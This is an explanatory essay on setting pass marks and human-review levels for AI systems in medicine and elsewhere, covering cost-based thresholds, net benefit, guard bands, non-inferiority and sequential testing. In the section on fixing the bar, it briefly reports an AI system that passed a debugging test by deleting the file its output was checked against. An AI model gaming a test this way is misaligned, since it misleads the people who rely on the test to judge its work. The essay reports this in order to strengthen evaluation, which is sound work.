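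The target is also far too low for dangerous decisions. Judging from the figures, about one in six of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that would have had no human review were wrong. That error rate might be tolerable in a first pass through old records but not in prescribing. The method allows a separate limit on severe errors, but the main test counted every wrong verdict equally.

### Reviewing everything, some cases or nothing

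Whether selective review is best depends on the harm each error causes as well as on the system. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 10,000 cases, each review costs $20, and reviewers catch half of the errors they see. The system flags 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 16 of the 20 errors. The table shows the harm prevented minus the cost of review.

| Harm per error | Review nothing | Review the 1,000 flagged cases | Review everything |
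|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | −$12,000 | −$190,000 |
| $10,000 | $0 | +$60,000 | −$100,000 |
| $1 million | $0 | +$7.98 million | +$9.8 million |

At $1,000 per error, any review costs more than it saves. At $10,000, reviewing only the flagged cases is better than reviewing everything or nothing. At $1 million, reviewing everything is worth the additional $180,000, even though it catches only two more errors. Reviewing everything becomes the better choice above $90,000 per error. That threshold would be higher if reviewers were more attentive with a shorter list, which seems likely because about one in 60 flagged cases contains an error, compared with one in 500 overall.

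Selective review loses its advantage if the flags are no better than chance. The 1,000 flagged cases would then contain two errors, and reviewers would catch one of them at a cost of $20,000. The flags also need testing where the system will be used, because flags that pick out its errors among one hospital's patients may miss them among another's.

If people review only the cases the system is unsure about, they will miss its confident errors, some of which may be severe. An organisation can reduce this danger by also selecting cases for review based on the harm an error could cause. Under conditions Utah officials proposed for the blood thinner apixaban, a patient who reports bleeding would go to a physician however confident the system was. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases can reveal common failures that both rules miss, but the sample would need to be very large to reveal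 rare ones.

If the harm is severe enough to justify reviewing every case, the organisation still has to test whether its reviewers catch errors. It can plant known errors among the cases and remove any that reviewers approve before the errors take effect. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they catch only five, the review provides little protection, and the organisation should give them more time, better information or fewer cases before relying on them to prevent harm. The planted errors should resemble dangerous mistakes the system could make, because a reviewer who spots a dose with an extra zero may still miss a plausible dose that is unsafe for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

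## Where to set the pass mark

Before an organisation reduces checking, it must decide how good the system has to be. The operating threshold determines which patients the system refers, and the acceptance threshold determines whether the organisation may rely on its referral decisions. Both should depend on how bad each kind of error is.

### When to refer a patient

Suppose a screening system estimates that a patient has a probability p of needing a specialist. Call the cost of a needless referral C_FP (for "false positive") and the cost of missing a sick patient C_FN (for "false negative"). If the clinic refers the patient, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the referral is needless only if the patient is healthy. If the clinic sends the patient home, the expected cost is p × C_FN. The clinic should therefore refer when

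p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a needless referral are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A clinic that follows this rule will knowingly refer many patients who are probably healthy.

The right threshold can vary from case to case within a single system. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that screens card payments for fraud. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%.

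Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure costs from different starting points by mistake. For the clinic, C_FN should be how much worse off a sick patient is if the clinic misses the disease than if it finds it. This excludes harm that treatment could not have prevented.

The rule works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 patients with an estimate of 5% are sick. A high AUC doesn't guarantee this. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every estimate of cancer risk by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might turn down a biopsy.

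A software update can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. A programme that sends only the top scores to a second radiologist should recheck its threshold after such an update.

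Accuracy gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, so a developer who tunes a system for accuracy is in effect choosing the 50% threshold. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. They point out that in criminal sentencing, accuracy gives wrongly imprisoning someone the same weight as wrongly releasing someone.

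### Net benefit

The same reasoning can show whether a system is worth using at all. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, counts the sick patients whom a system refers and subtracts the needless referrals, weighted by how bad they are:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 5%, t / (1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 needless referrals cancel out the benefit of finding one sick patient.

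In the 1,000-patient example, the system referred 160 sick patients and 40 healthy ones. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the system's net benefit is 0.160 − 0.040 / 19 = 0.158, which is as good as finding 158 sick patients per 1,000 with no needless referrals. Referring everyone would find all 180 sick patients but send 820 healthy people to a specialist, for a net benefit of 0.180 − 0.820 / 19 = 0.137. The table adds the lower cut-off from the same example.

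| Policy | Sick patients referred | Healthy patients referred | Net benefit if a miss is 19 times as bad | Net benefit if a miss is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original cut-off | 160 | 40 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Lower cut-off | 170 | 100 | 0.165 | 0.169 |
| Refer everyone | 180 | 820 | 0.137 | 0.172 |

The system is better than referring everyone at 19 times but worse at 99 times. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so the change in severity alone reverses the decision.

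With the original cut-off, the system spares 780 healthy people a referral and misses 20 sick ones, so referring everyone becomes the better choice once a miss is more than 780 / 20 = 39 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If a miss is 50 times as bad, as assumed earlier, the clinic would do better to refer everyone than to use the original cut-off, and better still to use the lower one. The lower cut-off beats referring everyone until a miss is 72 times as bad. It also beats the original cut-off whenever a miss is more than six times as bad, but its accuracy is 89% instead of 94%, so a clinic with a 90% pass mark for accuracy would reject it.

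If everyone is referred, a human examines every patient, so for severe enough errors the calculation supports the severity view. But it assumes that specialists catch every sick patient they see. If they catch 73%, the highest of the ophthalmologist figures given earlier, the reversal point moves from 39 to about 53. The calculation also assumes that there are enough specialists. A clinic with 300 appointments can't refer 1,000 people, so it can only give the appointments to the patients most at risk. Flores and colleagues recommend different metrics for such cases, because each referral takes a place from someone else.

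People have to set the severity ratio. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies it would be worth doing to find one aggressive prostate cancer. A doctor who answers "ten" is using a threshold of 10% and treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Answers will differ, since a father of young children may fear a missed cancer more than an older man does. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. In their invented example, using a prediction model is better than biopsying everyone unless the threshold is below 2 or 3%, which would mean treating a missed cancer as at least 30 to 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If nobody involved thinks a missed cancer is that bad, they can agree to use the model without agreeing on the exact ratio.

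The range has to be wide enough, though. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests tools that screen for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. In the eye-screening example, that range would stop at a ratio of 19, before the reversal.

The ranking of real products can also depend on how strict the requirement is. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two FDA-cleared systems for reading mammograms. The first had the higher AUC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the systems had to clear women without missing a single cancer, the first could clear only 16.7% of cases and the second 29.0%. At less strict settings, the first system left fewer cases for radiologists. A hospital that chose by AUC would therefore have picked the wrong system for the strictest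 use. However, the method chooses each cut-off by looking at the results, so "no missed cancers" is partly built in. Even in a fresh test, clearing 290 women with no missed cancers would only rule out a miss rate above about 1% of those cleared.

### Absolute and relative bars

An absolute bar is a fixed number, such as 85% sensitivity. It is easy to write into a contract and to audit, and poor current practice doesn't lower it. But it doesn't account for what happens to patients without the system. ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist, had a sensitivity of 87%. A 90% bar would have kept it out of use, although it notified specialists significantly sooner than usual care did.

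A relative bar compares the system with current practice, which is closer to what patients need to know. It takes more work, because someone has to measure how well doctors do on the same or similar cases. It can also be far too low. A system with 50% sensitivity would beat the ophthalmologists in two of the three studies cited earlier, yet it would miss half of the sick patients. When some doctors are much better than others, the result also depends largely on which doctors the system is compared with.

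No test of limited size can prove that a system is exactly as good as doctors. If the two were equal, the system would nearly always fail a test that required it to be significantly better. Researchers therefore often test for non-inferiority, which means they set a margin and check whether the results rule out the system being worse than doctors by more than that margin. Setting the margin means deciding how much harm to accept in return for some other benefit, and its size is easier to judge as a number of patients than as a percentage.

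Gommers and colleagues accepted a 20% margin in the MASAI trial, which allowed about 350 extra interval cancers per million women in exchange for 44% less reading. The top of the confidence interval was 18% above the usual rate, so the same data would have been inconclusive with a 10% margin. A trial designed for that margin would have needed nearly 400,000 women. The headline of epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) overstates the result, since the trial showed only that AI-assisted reading was not more than 20% worse.

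Losses within an allowed margin can also add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps updating an approved system. Each update had to be no more than 5 percentage points worse than the previous version on sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one of them. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update looked acceptable, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so after 16 updates the system would be 10 points worse on both.

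Comparing every update with the original version prevents this slide, but it lets an improved system fall back to its original performance. In another simulation, where updates alternately got better and worse, that policy had the worst results. Feng and colleagues had more success when they compared each update with every version approved so far and limited the overall rate of bad approvals. But the stricter policies were slower to approve large improvements.

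For a high-stakes use, it seems best to require that the system be non-inferior to current practice overall and stay within an absolute limit on the most harmful errors. Utah set such a limit for Nolla, which may not miss a single hard stop. The relative bar allows a useful but imperfect system to pass, while the absolute limit ensures that dangerous errors aren't accepted just because current practice is poor.

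### Why one table of bands can't fit every use

Under Kandikatla's default bands, accuracy above 90% counts as low risk in any use. *Clinical acceptance of software based on artificial intelligence technologies (radiology)* (2019) has a similar table for AUC: below 0.6 is unsuitable, 0.61 to 0.8 requires revision, and 0.81 or more is good enough for clinical validation. This pass mark is easier to defend because passing only qualifies a system for further testing. But both of Kim and colleagues' mammography systems would pass, and the table wouldn't show that the one with the lower AUC was better for the strictest use.

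The net benefit example shows that severity can reverse a decision while every metric stays the same, so no fixed score can mean "low risk" everywhere. The share of patients who need a specialist also matters. In the 1,000-patient example, that share was 18% and the system's precision was 80%. If the share were only 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 16%, moving the system from Kandikatla's medium band to below the high-risk band. Accuracy, however, can rise when fewer patients need a specialist. If 5% do, even a system that refers nobody is 95% accurate, which counts as low risk.

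The bands can be a convenient summary once an organisation has adjusted them to one use and one group of patients, as Kandikatla advises. Starting from the default numbers is a mistake, because 90% looks like a safety standard even when nobody has worked out the consequences of the other 10%.

### Fixing the bar before the test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design a test for dangerous AI abilities such as hacking. They should define it clearly enough that they will later agree on whether a system has crossed it. If the threshold is still open once the result is known, people can choose the one that gives the answer they want. If sensitivity comes out at 89%, a vendor can argue that 85% was always enough, and an opponent can argue for 95%.

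Kandikatla lets an organisation choose how to combine its metrics into one rating, and changing that method can have the same effect as changing the pass mark. In the eye-screening example, taking the worst band gives a medium rating, while using accuracy alone would give a low one. An organisation that picked the method after seeing the scores could therefore choose how much oversight it wanted.

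Repeated testing weakens a pass mark too. Suppose the pass mark is a measured sensitivity of 90% and the system's true sensitivity is 85%. In a test with 180 sick patients, the system has about a 3% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 versions that are no better, each on a new group of 180, the chance that at least one passes is close to 50%. The organisation should therefore count every attempt and test the chosen version again on new patients.

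The problem is worse when developers build and test a system on the same data. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, describe a model that uses 20 random numbers to predict an outcome that occurs in 10% of 500 patients. The model's true AUC is 0.50 because random numbers can't predict anything, but its AUC on the patients used to build it is typically about 0.70. The radiology table would rate a model with that score "revision required" instead of "unsuitable".

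An AI system may also find a way to pass that doesn't use the ability being tested. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging test that scored a system on whether its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, produced no output and got a nearly perfect score.

Sometimes the bar is wrong, as when OpenAI found that a coding benchmark rejected working code. An organisation should be able to change the bar in such cases, but it should record the reason, get approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the change, and apply the new bar to a new test.

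Software can make it harder to change a pass mark unnoticed. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a program that reads each metric and its acceptance threshold from a file, calculates the result and records any failure, including which groups it affects. In its strictest mode, the program stops the process when a system fails. Another mode only logs failures, and whoever controls the file can edit the threshold, so the organisation still needs rules about who may select that mode or change the threshold.

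### Who should set the bar

The developer knows what the system can do but profits if it passes, so it shouldn't set the pass mark alone. In Kim and colleagues' method, clinicians set the reliability targets. They know what usually happens after a missed cancer, but they may not weigh that harm as their patients would. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where a missed case can be fatal and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Medical training doesn't determine how to weigh one of those harms against the other.

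It makes sense to divide the task of setting the pass mark. Patients and clinicians can judge how bad each error is, and statisticians can turn those judgements into a threshold and a sample size. A regulator or hospital board with no financial stake can then approve the pass mark and publish it before the test. For a system that affects people who never chose to use it, such as facial recognition, a public authority should judge how bad each error is.

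Whoever chooses the metrics has much of the power, even if someone else sets the numbers. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that measurement choices affect what counts as a risk and how severe people think it is. If a vendor reports only agreement with doctors, a board can demand 98% or 99% agreement, but neither threshold will limit how many patients are harmed.

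### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a gap between the point at which an organisation acts and the point at which the system becomes too dangerous. Organisations need this gap because test results are uncertain, systems can change between tests, and responding takes time.

Suppose a hospital decides that a screening system must not work unsupervised if its sensitivity is below 85%. A test with 180 sick patients could overstate sensitivity by about 4 points. The hospital tests every three months and thinks sensitivity could fall by 1 point a month, which adds 3 points. Bringing reviewers back would take another month, which adds 1 more. The hospital should therefore start bringing them back when measured sensitivity falls below 93%. With ten times as many sick patients in each test, the possible overstatement would shrink from about 4 points to just over 1, and the hospital could wait until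 about 90%. Adding up the worst cases is cautious, since they will seldom all happen together.

Buffers can lead to unnecessary checks. If the alarm is set at 93%, a system with a true sensitivity of 92% would usually trigger it, and doctors would spend time checking a system that was still well above the danger point. If that happens often, managers will be tempted to ignore the alarm. A larger test is a better remedy than a smaller buffer, if the hospital can afford one.

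When a test measures a dangerous ability, the buffer goes below the danger level instead, and developers have to act before the score gets too high. Gekker and colleagues recommend including tasks that are easier than the danger level, so that developers can see a model getting closer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose preparing safeguards based on forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. They assume that abilities don't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. If a model went from well below the buffer to above the danger level between two tests, the buffer would give no warning.

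A buffer also needs a planned response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether developers state what level of safeguards they must have in place when a model reaches each risk threshold. A hospital could likewise decide in advance that doctors will review every negative result if the score is below 93%, and name the person who must order that review.

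## How to read results near the pass mark and metrics that disagree

Suppose a hospital will let the eye-screening system clear patients without a doctor's check if its sensitivity is at least 90%. The system caught 160 of the 180 sick patients in the test, or 88.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.5% to 92.7%. The hospital can't tell from this result whether the system meets the mark.

Testing more patients narrows the interval slowly. Getting it to plus or minus 2 points takes about 950 sick patients, which means screening about 5,300 people if 18% of them are sick. A score of 88.9% would still be borderline, because the interval would include 90%. It would take about 2,800 sick patients to bring the whole interval below 90%. The hospital therefore needs a rule for borderline results when it can't test enough patients to resolve them.

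### Why a bare cut-off fails

The simplest rule is to pass any system that scores at least 90% and fail the rest. With 180 sick patients, a system passes if it catches 162 of them and fails if it catches 161, although chance alone often moves the count by four or more.

A system whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% passes such a test about half the time. With 180 patients the figure is 56%, because a score of exactly 90% counts as a pass. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for factories that approve a production process when its measured quality reaches a fixed threshold. If the true quality is exactly at the threshold, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows, so collecting more data does not make the outcome predictable.

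A larger sample narrows the range of systems that have a substantial chance of getting the wrong verdict, but halving that range takes four times as many patients. With 180 sick patients, any system with a true sensitivity between about 88% and 92% has at least a one-in-six chance of getting the wrong verdict. With 1,800 sick patients, the range is about 89.3% to 90.7%.

A pass mark alone is much weaker evidence when a system can be tested repeatedly. If a system has an even chance of passing each test, it will pass at least one of three independent tests 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A hospital can give a system these extra chances without anyone cheating, by ordering a new test after every fail but never after a pass.

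### Requiring the lower bound to clear the mark

A stricter rule is to pass the system only if the lower end of its confidence interval is at or above 90%. In a test with 180 sick patients, it would have to catch 170 of them, or 94.4%. A system whose true rate is exactly 90% would then pass about 2.5% of the time, and would have about a 7% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

A good system can fail if its test is small. A system with a true sensitivity of 95% would fall short of 170 about 29% of the time. The hospital would need about 300 sick patients to give it a 90% chance of passing, and about 2,200 to give the same chance to a system with a true sensitivity of 92%. Developers whose systems are only slightly better than the mark therefore have to pay for much larger tests.

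The worked result of 160 doesn't pass, but it isn't evidence that the system is below 90%. The hospital should record it as "not shown to meet the mark" rather than "shown to miss it".

### Guard bands

Laboratories have the same problem when they test whether a product meets a legal limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces JCGM 106, the main international guide to such decisions. If a measured value is at the limit and the laboratory knows nothing else about the item, there is up to a 50% chance that accepting it is a mistake. The guide's remedy is a guard band, a gap between the limit for the true value and a stricter limit for the measured value.

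The width of the band usually depends on the measurement uncertainty, U, which is half the width of a 95% interval. For a 90% mark and 180 sick patients,

U = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 180) = 4.4 percentage points.

A guard band of one U raises the required score from 90% to 94.4%, or 170 patients. This is the same requirement as before, stated as a fixed score that the hospital can write into a contract.

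A laboratory may also keep the limit and restrict the uncertainty instead. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the body that accredits British laboratories, gives the example of passing a vehicle that weighs less than 2,200 kg only if the uncertainty is 100 kg or less. If the hospital required an uncertainty of at most 2 points, its test with 180 sick patients would be too small to pass any system near the mark. This rule prevents a tiny test from passing a system by luck, but a system whose true performance is exactly at the mark would still pass about half the time. UKAS calls a decision that takes no account of uncertainty "worthless", because nobody knows how likely it is to be wrong.

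### Who has to prove what

A guard band can also be set on the other side of the limit, so that only clear violations fail. OIML gives the example of a radar gun with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. The police carry the burden of proof, so a driver measured at 104 km/h gets no ticket, despite probably speeding. If the hospital applied this rule to AI systems, it would pass any system that it could not show to be below 90%, including one with a result of 160 out of 180.

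The choice should depend on which mistake is worse. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, state the rule for factories: approve only if

probability that the true value is below the mark ≤ cost of a wrong fail / (cost of a wrong pass + cost of a wrong fail).

If the system detects 160 of 180 positive cases and the hospital has no other information, the probability that the true sensitivity is below 90% is about 68%. The hospital should then pass the system only if a wrong fail is more than twice as bad as a wrong pass. If a wrong pass is 39 times as bad as a wrong fail, the probability has to be 2.5% or less. A guard band of one U achieves this.

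The next table applies this reasoning to several guard bands. The risks for each band come from *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) by ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies. The last column gives the cost ratio at which each band is the right one.

| Guard band | Patients the system must catch, out of 180 | Highest risk that a pass is wrong | How bad a wrong pass is, compared with a wrong fail |
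|---|---|---|---|
| One U below the mark | 155 | 97.5% | 1/39 as bad |
| None | 162 | 50% | Equally bad |
| 0.83 U above | 169 | 5% | 19 times as bad |
| One U above | 170 | 2.5% | 39 times as bad |
| 1.5 U above | 174 | 0.16% | About 600 times as bad |

These figures are approximate, particularly near 100%. ILAC also lists a band of three U, which here would require an impossible score of 103%. A hospital that wants that much certainty should use exact binomial probabilities. The cost rule treats every system below the mark as equally bad, although one at 70% would do far more harm than one at 89%.

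If a system will decide alone whether someone at risk of blindness sees a specialist, wrongly passing it is usually much worse than wrongly failing it, which would mean a few more months of doctors checking its work. The developer should therefore have to prove that the system meets the pass mark. For a system that sorts clinic letters, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, and it would be enough to check whether the result meets the pass mark. Wrongly failing a system can also do serious harm, such as leaving a remote clinic with no screening. In that case, it makes sense to require clear evidence that the system is bad before removing it.

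EU law does not settle who has to prove what. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a 2026 analysis of the AI Act's accuracy requirement, points out that the Act leaves open how an acceptance threshold should account for uncertainty. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) finds nothing in the Act about the level of confidence required for a claim of conformity. A provider with the result in the worked example could therefore argue for whichever rule lets it pass. ILAC expects laboratories and their customers to agree on the rule before measuring, and a hospital should fix its pass mark before a test for the same reason.

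### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A rule with three outcomes means the hospital doesn't have to pass or fail a system on weak evidence. The hospital passes the system if the whole interval is above 90%, fails it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. The table shows how often systems of different quality would get each outcome.

| Outcome | Patients caught, out of 180 | If true sensitivity is 85% | If it is 90% | If it is 95% |
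|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 170 or more | Under 0.1% | 2% | 71% |
| Inconclusive | 155 to 169 | 39% | 94% | 29% |
| Fail | 154 or fewer | 61% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The 160 falls in the middle zone. Clearly good and clearly bad systems almost never get the wrong verdict, but many get no verdict.

An inconclusive zone is of little use unless people know what to do with results that fall in it. Under the first edition of ILAC's guidelines, published in 1996, laboratories could not declare a pass or fail when the uncertainty range included the limit. This rule was so inconvenient that fewer laboratories adopted the guidelines than ILAC had hoped, according to *ILAC G8 Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (Uematsu, 2020), a Japanese presentation on the revised guidelines.

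Later rules attach an action or a clearer label to the middle zone. In one UKAS example, a pressure of up to 120 kPa passes, one above 130 kPa fails, and anything in between is marked "Retest". ILAC now offers four outcomes, including "conditional pass" for a result just inside the limit and "conditional fail" for one just outside it. The result in the worked example would be a conditional fail. These labels are more informative than "inconclusive", but a hospital that deployed every system with a conditional pass would again be using a bare cut-off.

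The hospital could decide in advance what it will do after testing the eye-screening system. If the system passes, doctors will stop reading its negative results. If the test is inconclusive, doctors will keep reading all of them during a further test. If the system fails, the hospital will return it to its developer.

### Testing in stages

If the hospital plans to test in stages, it can stop early when the answer is clear, but it can't just recalculate an ordinary confidence interval after each batch and stop when the result looks good. Doing that with five equal batches would pass a system exactly at the mark about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the same risk in automated research, where a system could keep running experiments until it gets the desired result.

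Group sequential testing corrects for the repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies a version called the Pocock method to AI models. For a 90% pass mark and up to five batches of 180 sick patients, the requirements would be roughly as follows.

| Sick patients tested so far | Patients the system must have caught to pass |
|---|---|
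| 180 | 172 (95.6%) |
| 360 | 338 (93.9%) |
| 540 | 503 (93.1%) |
| 720 | 668 (92.8%) |
| 900 | 832 (92.4%) |

A system with a true sensitivity of 95% has a 45% chance of passing at the first check and at least an 86% chance of passing by the second, so the hospital could usually stop before testing it on half of the 900 sick patients. Checking more than once raises the pass mark only slightly, from 828 of the 900 caught in a single test to 832.

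With 160 out of 180 at the first check, the hospital would continue to the second batch, which it may do only if it wrote the plan before the test began. If it adds patients because 160 was disappointing, it gives the system a second chance that the calculation doesn't allow for. It would do better to run a new test and judge those results on their own.

The sequential probability ratio test updates the verdict after every case by comparing how likely the results would be if the system were good with how likely they would be if it were bad. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes the method for testing AI agents, gives an example where "good" means a success rate of at least 90% and "bad" means 80% or less. Each success changes a running score by ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12, and each failure changes it by ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.69. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to +2.89.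 Otherwise, testing continues. These limits allow about a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one.

If the eye-screening system missed every ninth sick patient, it would pass this test after about 60 of them. That would mean only that a detection rate of 90% fits the data much better than 80% does. Suppose the hospital instead defined "good" as 95% and "bad" as 90%, and allowed a 2.5% chance of passing a bad system and a 10% chance of failing a good one. With the same pattern of misses, the system would then fail after about 80 sick patients. Whoever chooses the two hypotheses therefore decides the result for a system between 80% and 95%.

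Testing can also end without an answer because the money or time runs out. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) separates the rule for when to stop from the rule for what to conclude. A test plan needs both. Otherwise, a hospital that runs out of patients at 360 might treat an unfinished test as a pass.

These methods all assume that the hospital knows which errors to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. Its method builds on an old estimate from ecology. If 500 test runs reveal five kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is roughly 5 in 500, or 1%. The paper turns this estimate into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon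 as the bound is low enough. The bound covers how often new kinds of failure will appear but not how bad they will be, so a 1% chance may be acceptable if the new failure would be a formatting error, but not if it would delete a hospital's records.

### Non-inferior but not superior

A result that is unclear against a fixed pass mark can still be clear when compared with current practice. Suppose specialists are known to catch 85% of sick patients, and the hospital decided before the test to accept a system that catches up to 5 percentage points fewer. The system's interval of 83.5% to 92.7% is entirely above 80%, so the system is non-inferior to the specialists. The interval also includes 85%, so the test doesn't show that the system is better than the specialists.

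When a trial measures both the system and the doctors, the interval for the difference between them can lead to five conclusions. The table again uses a margin of 5 points.

| System's sensitivity minus doctors' (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +7 points | The system is better |
| −3 to +4 | Non-inferior, and possibly a little better or worse |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, but worse |
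| −8 to +2 | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −6 | The system is worse by more than the margin |

In the second row, the trial has ruled out the loss that the hospital was worried about, so the result isn't a failure. But it doesn't show that the system and the doctors are equally good. In the MASAI trial, for example, the rate of interval cancers with AI could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. A result like this supports a change only if the change brings some other benefit, such as freeing radiologists' time.

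In the third row, the system is both non-inferior and worse because the loss is real but smaller than the hospital had agreed to accept. With 180 sick patients in every 1,000 people screened, a loss of 4 points means about seven more missed patients.

Developers have to fix the non-inferiority margin in advance. Otherwise, a developer who fails to show superiority could always pick a margin just outside the confidence interval and claim non-inferiority. Careless measurement can also help a system pass. If the reference diagnoses are often wrong, the system and the doctors will both appear to make many errors, and a real difference between them will look smaller.

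*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines the two kinds of comparison for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts or tools. An update has to improve at least one main goal by a worthwhile amount and be non-inferior on every ability the organisation wants to protect. This prevents an agent from getting faster by becoming less careful. Lonkar has tested the statistics in simulations but not on a real agent.

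### When metrics disagree

Averaging is the most dangerous of the ways Kandikatla offers to combine metrics, because a good score on one metric can hide a bad score on another. The table compares the original eye-screening system with a hypothetical one that refers fewer people, again for 180 sick and 820 healthy patients.

| | Original system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 54 |
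| Healthy patients referred | 40 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Precision | 80.0% | 96.9% |
| Specificity | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Sensitivity | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Average of the four | 89.5% | 90.2% |

If the hospital required an average of 90%, it would reject the original system and accept one that misses almost three times as many sick patients. Three of the four metrics improve when the system refers fewer healthy people, so averaging them gives that goal most of the weight, even though nobody decided it should. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* recommends reporting metrics separately for this reason, but the hospital then has to set a threshold for each, which still means deciding which errors matter most.

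Averaging over repeated runs can also hide danger. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out a person's position in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. They trained the same design many times, because chance affects how each model turns out. One design easily passed a test based on its average, yet the weakest 5% of its models did more than ten times worse than random guessing. A mine would install only one of these models, so Platte and colleagues base the decision on the level that 95% of the models exceed.

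Judging a system by its worst metric avoids these problems but causes more false alarms. Suppose a hospital uses 20 independent metrics, and a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each one by chance alone. The chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure would be lower because real metrics overlap. Accuracy, precision and sensitivity, for example, are all calculated from the same four counts. The hospital could bring the overall chance down to about 5% by cutting the chance of a false fail to 0.25% per metric, but it would then miss more genuine failures.

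The problem is worse if the system must pass on every metric. A good system with a 90% chance of clearing each of 20 marks would clear all of them only 12% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Managers who repeatedly see sound systems fail will probably start to excuse failures, including those that reveal serious faults.

The best compromise is usually to choose a few key metrics by severity before the test and require the system to pass all of them. For eye screening, these might be overall sensitivity and sensitivity for disease that threatens sight. Failing any other metric would lead to an investigation rather than automatic rejection. The hospital could retest that metric on new patients, and a sound system would fail both times by chance in only 1 of 400 cases. The rule still depends on choosing the right key metrics, because a hospital that chose accuracy would prefer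 the rival.

Some requirements shouldn't be traded off. Lonkar treats limits on an agent's permissions and access to data as conditions that no score can outweigh. A prescribing system that ignores a recorded allergy should likewise fail, however well it performs on other measures.

### When the reference answers are in doubt

A score near the pass mark can change when experts disagree about who was sick. Suppose the developer asks a second expert to recheck the 20 patients the system missed, and the expert decides that four of them didn't need a specialist. Sensitivity becomes 160 out of 176, or 90.9%, and the system reaches the pass mark.

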